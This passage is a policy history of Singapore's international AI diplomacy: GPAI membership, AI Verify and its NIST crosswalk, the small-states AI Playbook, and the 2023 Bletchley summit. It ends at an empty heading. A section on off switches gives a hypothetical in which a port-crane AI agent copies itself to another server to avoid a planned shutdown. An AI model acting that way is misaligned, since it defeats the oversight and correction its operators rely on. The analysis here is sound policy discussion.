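# Singapore's international AI governance diplomacy under Lee Hsien Loong

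## Why Singapore wanted a say in AI rules

Singapore is a city-state of about six million people in Southeast Asia. Lee Hsien Loong was its prime minister from August 2004 until May 2024, when he handed over to Lawrence Wong. In his last four years in office, Singapore became unusually active in the international politics of artificial intelligence. It took three steps, none of which created legal obligations for anyone: it became a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body; endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most capable AI models; and led work on a common AI guide for Southeast Asia.

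Two of Lee's ministers, Josephine Teo and foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan, made most of the public case for this activity. Teo had been minister for communications and information since 15 May 2021, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo at Tallinn Digital Summit* (2023) (MDDI is the later name of her ministry). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) supported them, writing most of Singapore's AI guidance and building its testing tools. IMDA describes itself as an economic developer, regulator and "social leveller", which probably helps explain why its AI guidance reads more as advice to businesses than as instruction.

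### The argument from size

The ministers started from the expectation that Singapore would use AI heavily but depend on others to build most of it. "We are not going to invent the large language models," said Balakrishnan (2023) in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Remarks at the 78th UNGA*, a talk at a United Nations side event on 18 September. In his view, Singapore could not compete with Silicon Valley but could be a node that Silicon Valley needs. He pointed out that the country's trade is three times its GDP and that it matters to the world only as a junction in a network. In *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's virtual interview*, Teo (2023) said that a country with a small workforce has more to gain than most from a technology that multiplies what each worker can do.

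A Singapore firm that sells a credit-scoring model to a bank in Frankfurt has to satisfy European requirements, even if no one in Singapore helped write them. Singapore has much less influence over foreign developers. The European Union can make access to hundreds of millions of consumers conditional on its rules, but a market of six million gives a foreign developer little reason to redesign a product, and a demanding national rule might keep the product out. Teo made a milder version of this point at the Tallinn Digital Summit in September 2023, saying that many of the digital services citizens use are global and that a single country can hardly design a governance framework without considering how it fits with those of other countries. This is why Singapore's officials constantly talk about interoperability, which means that work done to meet one country's rules counts towards meeting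 another's.

A country in this position will prefer rules that many states negotiate together to rules that strong states make alone. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan said so twice in two days. On 21 September 2023 he addressed a reception for the Forum of Small States (FOSS), an informal United Nations group of 108 countries that Singapore convenes. He said that multilateralism and international law are "the only game in town" for small states (Balakrishnan 2023, *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Remarks*). They therefore had to amplify their voice and help shape international norms, "including technical standards", to get a level playing field.

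The next day he spoke to the General Assembly. In *National Statement by Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, Balakrishnan (2023) argued that a "tiny, vulnerable, open island city state" has to support the United Nations and a rules-based system because that system gives it room to exercise its autonomy. The speech's AI passage is largely about war. Balakrishnan warned that AI-enabled weapons will cut the time leaders have to decide, and that people may lose their part in firing decisions while still being exposed to fire. He wanted a global dialogue on oversight of such weapons, starting at the United Nations. He said less about civilian AI. He welcomed the Secretary-General's new advisory body on AI, promised support for global digital rules and norms, and said that many small states would need help to use the technology at all. The commercial side of the small-state argument is easier to find in the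 reception speech, which briefly mentions technical standards.

Governments can agree that AI should be fair without settling which kind of error counts as unfair, how a firm should measure it, or what records the firm should keep. Specialists settle those questions later, in standards and testing documents. A country with no market power can still influence those documents if it employs competent people and brings a draft.

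Lee's own best-known contribution to this line of thought was about trade and industrial policy. On 8 November 2023 John Micklethwait, the editor-in-chief of Bloomberg, asked him whether Donald Trump's plan for a 10% tariff on everything would end the global age. Lee (2023) replied, in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum 2023*, that the trend was already bad without Trump. He cited the Inflation Reduction Act and CHIPS, two American programmes of industrial subsidy, as cases of a country deciding to make its own rules instead of relying on rules that states negotiate together. If everybody did the same, "there will not be any rules and we will all be in difficulty". Micklethwait's next question was about AI, which he introduced as an area where people do want rules. Lee talked about the technology and how little governments understand of it, but did not repeat his argument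 about rules. The ministers' case for AI follows the same reasoning as Lee's case for trade, and it is reasonable to see one outlook behind both, but it was the ministers who applied that reasoning to AI.

One weakness in the argument is that small states cannot make large ones negotiate. Teo came close to addressing this in Tallinn, when the discussion turned to whether the world needs a global AI agency. Her models were bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which are backed by treaties and have enforceable standards. She added that the groundwork for such bodies took many years. In the meantime, she recommended something like the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which began with just over 20 countries and more than doubled its membership by admitting any state prepared to enforce the same rules. The Singapore government thought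 of its own work on AI governance as groundwork, which helps explain why that work was so modest. It was still far from the models Teo cited, since nothing Singapore put forward on AI had an enforcement mechanism.

### What Singapore had to offer

The oldest piece was the Model AI Governance Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI, which the government issued in 2019 and revised in 2020. According to *AI Verify*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), the framework advises firms to know where their data came from, keep separate datasets for training and testing, tell customers in plain language when they use AI, and give people a way to request a review of a decision. Organisations can use a self-assessment guide to compare their practice with the framework. In 2024, IMDA sought international comment on a draft companion framework for generative AI, which it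 describes in *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024).

A firm can say that it follows guidance of this sort, and nobody can tell whether it does. AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with a software toolkit, was an attempt to address this problem. IMDA and the data protection regulator released a pilot version on 25 May 2022 and open-sourced the code on 7 June 2023, after consulting companies that included Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. Balakrishnan said in September 2023 that the foundation, which looks after the toolkit, had more than 60 member organisations, and Teo put the number at over 90 two months later.

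AI Verify covers 11 principles, including transparency, safety, fairness and accountability. The software runs technical tests on the model for three of them (explainability, robustness and fairness). The firm also completes a checklist covering all 11 principles, answering yes, no or not applicable and supporting each yes with documents. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) illustrates the result with an invented company whose model predicts whether loan applicants will default. The company answers yes to 32 of 85 process checks, no to 29 and not applicable to 24. When the software altered the input data in the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26%.

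AI Verify has no pass mark, so its reports provide evidence about a system rather than a judgement on it. This report notes that the drop is large and suggests ways to make the model more robust. IMDA wanted to supply a measurement and let each industry work out its own thresholds. That is defensible for a small country that wants others to adopt its tool, since thresholds are what governments disagree about. The 2023 version was meant for older, predictive models and did not cover generative AI, the technology that had put AI on the diplomatic agenda.

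The most concrete diplomatic use of AI Verify came in October 2023. In January of that year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that sorts an organisation's duties under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. NIST and IMDA then produced a "crosswalk", a table that matches each category of the American framework to the corresponding parts of AI Verify. Teo and Balakrishnan were in Washington for the announcement on 13 October as joint chairs of the Singapore side in a new dialogue on emerging technologies. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023) called the crosswalk the first joint mapping either government had completed with another, and promised lower compliance costs but gave no figure.

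One row of the table shows where a saving could come from. The American category "Govern 6" calls for policies and procedures for risks from third-party software, data and other supply-chain problems. NIST (2023) lists several AI Verify items beside it, including Reproducibility 3.13 and Accountability 9.5. FPF's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024) gives their wording. Under 3.13, a firm that uses a third-party model should assess the vendor's claim about the model's accuracy. Under 9.5, it should assess whether a bought-in "black box" model suits its intended use, and what the model's limits are.

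Suppose a Singapore lender buys a scoring model from abroad. It checks the vendor's accuracy figure against its own loan records, writes down the kinds of applicant for whom the model works badly, and files both documents for AI Verify. If an American partner asks how the lender handles third-party risk under the NIST framework, the lender can look up Govern 6 in the table matching the two frameworks, see that AI Verify items 3.13 and 9.5 count towards it, and send the same two documents. Without the table, its staff would have to match the items themselves or do a second assessment. They would still have to cover the row's other items, on data governance, fallback systems and privacy notices, but they would not have to repeat the vendor check. The row is useful to Singapore because the country buys most of its AI from abroad.

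The crosswalk's value is hard to judge, but it can be overstated. FPF's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* goes too far in holding that its practical relevance for organisations active in both countries "cannot be overstated". Both frameworks are voluntary, so the crosswalk frees no firm from any legal obligation. It leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST has no equivalent toolkit, although FPF points out that firms can still use the test results as evidence under the American framework. The matching is also loose, since a single AI Verify item can appear under several American categories.

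According to FPF, NIST was still running public working groups on its own framework when IMDA released AI Verify in 2022, and the two agencies began working together then. Releasing AI Verify early got Singapore's officials into discussions with the standards body of the country whose companies build much of the AI that Singapore uses. FPF does not credit Singapore with any of the wording in the American framework, so this was access more than influence. The cooperation continued, and NIST (2025) published a second crosswalk, this one for generative AI, in May 2025, a year after Lee left office.

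### The Forum of Small States and its AI Playbook

A deal with Washington helps Singapore, but the claim that small states in general need a voice requires support from other small states. For that, the government could turn to the Forum of Small States (FOSS), an informal, non-ideological group that Singapore helped set up in New York in 1992. Balakrishnan reminded its 108 members at the reception that they are a majority of the United Nations. They come from every region and level of development, however, and do not vote as a bloc. He described the forum as a clearing house for information and training, and noted that ambassadors from member states often run important negotiations. At the time, Rwanda and Sweden were leading the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation.

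In October 2022 Singapore added a digital policy arm, Digital FOSS, to the Forum of Small States (FOSS). From 2023 it ran one-week courses for officials and diplomats, which had drawn participants from more than 25 countries by the autumn of 2024. The members also wanted a collection of examples of how other governments had approached AI policy. Human Resources Online reported that consultations on it began at the start of 2024. According to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, Singapore and Rwanda announced the project on 30 May 2024 at a meeting of 18 member states. They launched the finished text in New York on 22 September. Lee had left office in mid-May, so the collection was prepared under his government but published under Wong's.

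IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) groups the difficulties that members reported into four categories: access to resources and funding, small domestic markets, access to data, and a shortage of expertise. According to the playbook, small states lack economies of scale and a significant voice in how AI develops internationally because their markets are small. IMDA adds that global discussion of AI rules may not properly consider small states' circumstances.

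The rest of the Playbook gives examples in four chapters, covering skills and infrastructure, the use of AI in industry and government, trust and safety, and international partnerships. In Rwanda, which has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, chatbots guide call-centre nurses through questions that identify urgent cases. Mauritius flies drones over its cane fields. Estonia trains a tenth of its public employees each year. The Playbook's advice on regulation is cautious. A government can start with its existing laws, such as those on privacy or misinformation, check whether they are adequate, and add industry guidelines. *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the Playbook as another set of best practices in keeping with Singapore's pragmatic, pro-business stance. That seems right. A ministry with three people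 working on AI would find the Playbook useful, but it contains no common negotiating position.

### Can a rich hub speak for poorer small states?

Singapore is small, but it has enough of most things on the Playbook's list. In RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), doctoral student Pong Soon Wu counts over 70 data centres, more than 25 undersea cables and two national supercomputers there. Amazon's cloud business is investing a further S$12 billion by 2028, and the government has committed more than S$1 billion to its AI strategy. These resources set Singapore apart from small states such as Lesotho and Timor-Leste.

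In the Playbook's opening pages, an official from Libya remarked on the "noticeable disparity" between small countries in AI, and asked for exchange visits and help with adopting the technology. Slovakia's ministry instead wrote that building consensus on AI governance helps small states open interoperable markets for their businesses. Singapore's interests are much closer to Slovakia's, because interoperability is worth most to countries with firms that sell AI abroad and is less urgent for governments that cannot yet afford computing power.

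The book's examples also come mostly from high-income countries. IMDA asked all members for information and thanks 24 countries for contributing, including Cambodia, Sierra Leone and Zambia. But only three of the 14 national case studies come from outside the high-income world, two from Rwanda and one from Mauritius. The chapter on trust and safety, which deals with rules, uses national cases only from Singapore, New Zealand and Malta. Poorer members may have had fewer AI policies to describe in 2024, but they appear in the book mostly as countries that need support.

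The government's answer is that it convenes small states and does not represent them. "It cannot be a few speaking for all of us," Teo told a European audience in November 2023, calling for smaller and developing countries to have a voice. At the May 2024 meeting she argued that small states could become "a credible force in digital governance" by building up one another's capacity. Rwanda's role as co-author and the training courses fit this argument. It is a fairly convincing defence of the process, because FOSS is voluntary and a poor state loses nothing by joining. It is a weaker defence of the agenda. Singapore runs the courses, compiles the handbook and offers its own toolkit as the example of how to test AI. This shapes what the members come to think of as normal, so Teo's objection to a few speaking for all applies to Singapore as well.

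By 2026 Teo was making the case somewhat differently, though it still rested on Singapore's dependence on others. On 20 February Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, compared AI with aviation, saying that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus but has to care how aircraft are made, maintained and guided because millions of people pass through its airport. She rejected pursuing "sovereign AI" by keeping everything within one's own shores, which she said was not achievable and would cost many countries access to the best systems. She also still supported the United Nations. The same day Teo (2026), in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations*, praised its legitimacy as AI initiatives multiplied and asked for training so that all countries could engage with the technical evidence. In July Teo (2026), in *Transcript of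 Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, reported work with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on a common method for testing generative AI, which is more or less the voice in technical standards that Balakrishnan had asked for.

The rivalry between the United States and China had become the main concern. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*, Teo (2026) said Singapore aimed to remain a "trusted node", a place whose companies keep their access to the most advanced technology because suppliers trust that nobody there will abuse it. She said the country's choices sometimes match one power's and sometimes the other's, but "they always align with our own interests". Balakrishnan had already spoken of a node in 2023. This argument applies to technology hubs, which most members of FOSS are not. Singapore still mainly offered them help,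 recently including the Singapore Digital Gateway, which Teo (2025) announced in *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting* as a way to make the country's frameworks and playbooks available worldwide.

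## A founding seat in the Global Partnership on AI

The Forum of Small States came to AI fairly late. Singapore's first seat in an international body devoted to AI was in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which it helped found in June 2020, more than two years before Digital FOSS existed. Canada and France, not Singapore, had designed GPAI, largely for reasons of their own.

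In a joint statement in June 2018, Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the panel that assesses climate science for the world's governments. Andrew Wyckoff's *A new institution for governing AI* (Brookings, 2024) says both countries had AI industries to promote and saw the panel as a check on the free-wheeling American approach. Every member of the G7 group of rich democracies supported it except the United States.

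The United States reversed its position and joined the group in May 2020. White House officials had feared that the group would hurt American technology companies, even though its recommendations would not be binding, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020). Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that shared democratic principles were needed to counter China's record of "twisting technology" (Daily Excelsior, *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*). Wyckoff adds that the Trump administration insisted on a new name because it wanted no association with climate change. It also supported putting the secretariat at the Paris-based Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies.

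Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI on 15 June 2020. In their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised to support AI consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values", as set out in the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. Singapore was the only founder from Southeast Asia and, with India, one of only two founding countries outside the OECD.

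### What members did and what they owed

GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes how the partnership was organised. A council of ministers set the direction and made the final decisions, including on who could join. A steering committee of officials and outside experts turned that direction into work plans, and the secretariat at the OECD supported both bodies. Between 100 and 150 experts from universities, companies, trade unions, civil society and governments did the substantive work in four working groups, volunteering six to eight hours a month. A centre in Montreal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and one in Paris supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation.

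Membership required little of a government. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), it created no legally binding rights or obligations. A member had to commit itself to responsible AI and to the values in the OECD's Recommendation. It was also expected to pay an equal share of the secretariat's budget, though contributions were mostly voluntary in the first years. It did not have to change a law, adopt a technical standard or follow the experts' advice. A member could leave at any time by sending a letter, and the other ministers could expel it by a two-thirds vote if they found that it had acted against the shared values. The founders had earlier considered a slightly stronger commitment. In the French government's draft fact sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, participating countries were to "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. By 2022 the ministers'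 job was to welcome the experts' reports and discuss them.

The members also agreed that GPAI would apply existing principles rather than develop "high-level AI norms or policy", and that it would stay out of national defence. If a member objected to a proposal, the council decided by a two-thirds majority, so Singapore's vote formally counted for as much as America's. Singapore wanted a say in AI rules, but this equal vote was in a body that had decided not to write any. The seat was useful mainly because it put Singapore in contact with officials and specialists from the governments that would be writing rules elsewhere.

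### Singapore's experts and the privacy project

In June 2022 IMDA announced that Singapore contributed "actively" through expert groups such as data governance and commercialisation, and the membership lists support this. Laurence Liew of AI Singapore, the national AI programme, is listed as a co-chair of the *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation* with Françoise Soulié-Fogelman of Hub France IA. The group tried to move AI research into products, especially in small firms. Its experts built an online portal with advice for such firms and wrote guides to intellectual property and to contracts for sharing data and models. Yeong Zee Kin of IMDA sat in the *Working Group on Data Governance*. GPAI's experts served as individuals and did not represent their countries, but people from Singapore's public AI bodies could still help choose and shape projects.

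The best-documented contribution began on 1 June 2022, when IMDA signed an agreement with the Montreal centre, known as CEIMIA, to work on privacy-enhancing technologies. These are methods for analysing data without exposing it. On the same day Josephine Teo announced the Digital Trust Centre, which was to carry out the work. According to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Singapore Grows Trust in the Digital Environment* (2022), IMDA and the National Research Foundation put S$50 million into the centre, which Nanyang Technological University hosts. Its tasks were to research "trust technologies", help firms try them out and train 100 specialists. (The government later made it the country's AI safety institute.)

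Federated learning is one of these methods. GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity* explains it as several organisations training an AI model together while each keeps its data at home. Suppose that a hospital in Singapore and one in Montreal want to predict which patients with a new infection will need intensive care, and that neither may send its records abroad. Both start with the same model. The Singapore hospital trains its copy on 3,000 patients, and the Montreal hospital trains its copy on 1,000. Each then sends a coordinator the numbers inside its model, but no records. If the Singapore copy now gives a patient's age a weight of 0.04 and the Montreal copy gives it 0.08, the coordinator averages the two in proportion to the number of patients:

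$$\frac{3000 \times 0.04 + 1000 \times 0.08}{4000} = 0.05$$

The coordinator does this for every number in the model and sends the results back to the hospitals, which continue training from there. After enough rounds, the hospitals share a model trained on data from 4,000 patients, and no patient record has left either hospital.

The method doesn't fully protect privacy, because a determined analyst can sometimes work out facts about individual patients from a model's numbers. Hospitals may add random noise to the numbers, which makes the model less accurate, or encrypt them so that the coordinator can read only the average. A lawyer may still have to decide whether numbers derived from patient records count as personal data.

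GPAI's data governance group finished a scoping study in July 2022, with help from the consulting firm Capgemini, and chose to focus on data sharing that would make societies more resilient to pandemics. According to *Overcoming Data Barriers via Trustworthy Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), IMDA then joined as a partner for a demonstration, which the Digital Trust Centre delivered. The report on the demonstration came out in November 2023.

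IMDA had hoped the work would feed into international standards, where the small-state argument expects a country like Singapore to have influence. The published summary of the finished project mentions "lessons learnt" but no standard. IMDA has since issued a technical guide to federated learning, which it says draws on its own trial programme for firms. The project gave a new Singapore institute a foreign partner and a first international job, but it is harder to show that the project changed how anyone outside Singapore handles data.

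### Was GPAI a coalition against China?

China was not a member of GPAI, and at least one founder saw the partnership as a way to counter China. Singapore's membership seems at odds with what Lee told John Micklethwait of Bloomberg on 17 November 2020, five months after the launch (Prime Minister's Office Singapore, *Interview with PM Lee Hsien Loong*, 2020). Micklethwait asked him about the idea that Joe Biden, then president-elect, might build a coalition of democracies that would include Singapore, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea. Lee said that everyone wanted to work with the United States, but he doubted that many countries would join "a coalition against those who have been excluded", and he named China as the main country excluded. He did not think a "Cold War style" line-up was likely.

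Lee's word was "against", so his remark does not amount to a refusal to join any group without China in it. In the same answer he accepted that countries would form alliances and look for common cause. He was not talking about AI, and neither man mentioned GPAI. The closest he came to the subject was in a later exchange about 5G networks, when he said that Singapore had set strict security requirements, "did not rule anybody out", and let the operators choose their suppliers.

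By that standard, GPAI doesn't look much like the coalition Lee had in mind. Its members ran studies and demonstrations, and did not have to restrict trade with China, refuse Chinese technology or vote together elsewhere. Membership was formally open to any country that endorsed the OECD's principles, which had already become the basis for the AI principles of the G20, to which China belongs. Kratsios's remarks describe something close to what Lee rejected, and Wyckoff also reports that the Americans wanted a coalition that would isolate China. But that was one member's motive for joining, and the terms of membership did not commit Singapore to isolating China.

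Lee also said in his answer that when countries work out changes to the world order, "you want everybody in the discussion", but GPAI did not include everybody. An applicant had to show a record of advancing AI "grounded in human rights" and win the support of two-thirds of the existing members, and China was never likely to meet these conditions. Singapore could reasonably reply that a partnership for applied research was not a forum for settling the world order, and that it could join discussions with China elsewhere, as it did at the Bletchley summit in 2023.

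Later events also suggest that GPAI members did not see joining as picking a side. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a body promoted by China. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists GPAI members Brazil and Serbia among the signatories.

### What went wrong, and the merger with the OECD

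GPAI's main problem was its design. Wyckoff, who had earlier run the OECD directorate responsible for AI policy, argues that Canada and France wanted an independent institution under their leadership. Their two centres organised all the substantive work, and the other members felt little ownership of it. The centres also made funding difficult, because governments can pay an international organisation far more easily than another government's institute. To attract members, the founders had let them expect small or voluntary contributions. This led to staff turnover. Wyckoff thinks a new body of this kind needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

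Wyckoff considers the confusion about GPAI's mission more damaging still. Many experts joined believing they would make policy recommendations, but the United States and some large European countries had insisted from the outset that governments would make policy in places like the OECD and that GPAI would supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated, and Wyckoff sees "a dearth of useful outputs". The data governance group alone published a dozen documents in 2022, nine of them on data and justice, so his complaint must be about the usefulness of GPAI's outputs rather than their number. He compares them unfavourably with the OECD's own AI work, though he is not a neutral judge of that work.

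Singapore's experience fits some of this. Its main project ran through the Montreal centre and relied on an institute that Singapore had paid for at home. But the project was the sort of practical work that the governments had asked for. A member with money and a capable agency could get something done at GPAI, though a poorer small state would have found it much harder.

GPAI faced a crisis over the hosting of its secretariat when an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD ran out in December 2023 and talks on a replacement failed. The members secured another six months. According to a concept note by the secretariat, GPAI (2024), a working group then offered them a choice between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and merging with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. They chose the merger on 7 March 2024, while Lee was still prime minister, and announced it in New Delhi that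 July, after he had left office.

OECD (2024) put the combined membership at 44 countries "on an equal footing". Six of them, including Singapore, were outside the OECD. The secretariat defined equal footing as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect" of how the partnership operates, and it planned to open its jobs to nationals of every member. The annual fee for countries that do not pay into the OECD's core budget fell from €54,000 to €20,000. The centres, which by then included one in Tokyo, kept a place in the steering group but could no longer publish under the GPAI name without the members' approval.

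This answered most of Wyckoff's criticisms, and he welcomed it. For Singapore, the change in voting may matter more than the lower fee. The old council could outvote a member, but the new partnership decides by consensus, so every member, large or small, has a veto, and any one of them can now keep China out. The secretariat acknowledged a limit to this equality. The partnership approves its own budget, but that budget is part of the OECD's, and Singapore has no seat among the countries that adopt the OECD budget.

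### GPAI in 2026

The partnership now has 46 member countries and the European Union, according to *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. China is still not a member, and Singapore is still the only member from Southeast Asia. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined most recently. Because Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, its admission makes it hard to read the founders' phrase about democratic values as a strict condition of membership.

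Singapore, a founding member, became co-chair with South Korea in 2026, according to IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). On 20 February, Teo and the South Korean minister Bae Kyung-hoon led the ministers' meeting in New Delhi. The projects in their summary, GPAI (2026), are mostly practical and include live data on computing capacity and investment, a catalogue of tools for testing AI, analysis of AI agents, and a voluntary scheme under which developers of advanced AI report on how they manage risks. These projects do not bind the members, and neither did GPAI's work in 2020.

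One project, the AI Policy Toolkit, is aimed at Singapore's neighbours. It helps a government map its existing AI policies, decide what to do next and look up what other countries have tried. The secretariat and Thailand's foreign ministry held a workshop on it in 2026, following one in Bangkok the year before, with support from Japan and Britain (OECD, 2026). *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials who came wanted help putting reforms in order as well as finding gaps. It gives Singapore's mixture of existing law, voluntary guidance and AI Verify as its example of a practical approach.

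## The Bletchley summit and cooperation on safety testing

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Lee himself took part in the summit, which was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Britain wanted China to attend, whereas GPAI did not include China and made no AI policy.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited Lee to the Bletchley summit. The two had met at the G20 summit in New Delhi on 9 September and raised their countries' relations to a "Strategic Partnership", according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Declaration on the Singapore-United Kingdom Strategic Partnership* (2023). The UK government's text, *Joint Declaration by the Prime Ministers*, is mostly about trade, defence, energy and research. AI comes up in one clause, where the two governments promise to "jointly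 engage on and influence" international standards and guidelines for new technologies. In *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs pointed to that clause and noted that the invitation came after the partnership, but did not say that one led to the other. Britain probably had other reasons too, since IMDA already had a working test toolkit in AI Verify.

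Teo travelled to Britain and chaired a first-day discussion about losing control of frontier AI. Lee joined the leaders' session by video on the second day.

### Two texts, two groups of countries

All the countries at the summit agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, plus the European Union. They accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or developers' failure to keep them in line with human intent. Governments were to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and adopt domestic policies suited to them. They asked developers to test their models for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

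The Bletchley Declaration is not binding. The governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", but they set no deadlines and appointed nobody to monitor compliance. Singapore gave up nothing by agreeing, because the governments accepted that national approaches will differ and endorsed "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, which is close to how Singapore's ministers describe their own. As a small state that hopes for common rules, Singapore did benefit from the United States and China agreeing in the same document that frontier risks call for international cooperation.

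A smaller group, without China, issued the statement on safety testing a day later. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Under the statement, most of the work falls to the governments of countries where companies develop frontier models. If an American company were about to release a model that hospitals in Singapore would use, the US government would ensure that outsiders tested the model before and after release, for instance to check whether it helps an attacker break into a hospital's network. It would then plan to share the results with Singapore where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Singapore would remain responsible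 for protecting its own citizens. None of the ten companies is Singaporean, so Singapore stood to gain mainly from reading other governments' test results, and those governments would decide which results to share.

Companies were to devise and run their own safety tests and fix the weaknesses they found. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that the companies also agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but the testing statement contains no such promise. Hirdaramani wrote in *The UK's AI Safety Summit* that ten countries had "signed" a testing plan, but the testing statement is a chair's account of what the participants recognised and planned, and is no more binding than the Declaration.

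China is probably absent from the second list because the tests were to cover national security risks, and governments were to work with others that had "aligned interests". Lee had said in 2020 that he wanted everybody in the discussion when countries work out changes to the world order. The Declaration came much closer to that than the testing statement did. Singapore joined both, and was the only Southeast Asian country in the testing group and by far its smallest member.

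### What Lee said

The Foreign Ministry announced beforehand that Lee would talk about Singapore's "practical, risk-based approach" to AI, the value of involving many kinds of participants, and collaboration on safety. The government does not seem to have published a transcript of his remarks to the other leaders.

Lee posted a statement on Facebook afterwards, which Singapore's Economic Development Board (2023) quoted. He wrote that AI systems "must be imbued with human context and human values", whether a self-driving car is making a decision or a doctor is relying on an AI diagnosis. He welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute and its cooperation with Singapore on safety testing, and mentioned AI Verify as one of Singapore's measures. The statement was courteous and very general. Lee did not explain whose values he meant or how engineers would build them in, and his examples were not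 frontier models.

Lee was much franker six days later at the Bloomberg dinner in Singapore, where he told John Micklethwait that he had only a vague idea of how the technology worked and that even the researchers probably did not know where it was going. He said ten times more chips might be enough to produce a machine with judgement and empathy, or it might take another conceptual breakthrough. He saw no reason in principle why people could not build a machine that thinks and acts like a person, though he knew that some philosophers disagree.

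Lee said governments needed experience of using AI, and of its pitfalls, so they could make smart decisions "to regulate it as we go along". He admitted that in his government, and he thought in most others, "the tech people know more about this than the government people". Some of those tech people were worried, he said, and governments had reason to pay attention.

Lee warned against relying on an off switch. If a machine is as smart as its makers, he said, they cannot count on building it "stupid enough to be killed". He said people imagine a special button that will make the machine obey, but they will not have thought of all the consequences.

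### Does a practical approach deal with the off switch?

Lee's argument does not explain why a clever machine would resist being switched off, since intelligence alone gives it no reason to. AI safety researchers usually explain this by the machine's goal. A system cannot finish its assigned job once it is off, so one that plans well enough may treat the switch as an obstacle. For example, suppose an AI agent runs the cranes in a port, with orders to keep the containers moving and a rule against disabling the stop button. It might instead copy itself to a second server before a planned shutdown, which breaks no rule that its makers thought to write. Lee's point about consequences is that the makers cannot write all such rules in advance if the machine is as clever as they are.

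People at the summit had asked for the kind of AI off switch that Lee doubted anyone could build. The roundtable on science called for "non-removable off switches", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), and the chair's summary mentions an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.

Singapore's practical, risk-based approach was made for AI systems whose failures can be corrected. Under this approach, a government lets firms use AI, watches what goes wrong, issues guidance and tightens it where necessary. This is sensible for a lending model that turns out to be biased, because the bank can correct the model and compensate its customers. It is much less reassuring for a system that resists correction, because the first serious failure could be irreversible.

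Lee talked about regulating from experience right after describing AI assistants that draft a paragraph or a short note. He put the arrival of a thinking machine at some unknown date, and he did not claim that the same approach would handle it. So he can fairly be read as having a policy for current AI while leaving open how to regulate a thinking machine. But someone has to recognize when such a machine has arrived, and Lee had just said that governments know less than the companies.

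Testing before release could help with Lee's worry, because it gives a government some experience of a model's dangerous behaviour before anyone depends on the model. The testing statement therefore did more to address that worry than anything else Singapore agreed to at Bletchley, although Lee did not make the connection at the dinner.

Teo's roundtable had discussed stronger measures. By the British account, participants thought current models were fairly easy to control, but that nobody could rule out an existential risk from later ones. They considered greater restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause". The account summarised a discussion, not Singapore's policy, but Teo did take the risk seriously. In December she told a conference that autonomous agents might act against the interests of human societies, and that there was "no reason why it cannot happen".

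### From the summit to a safety institute

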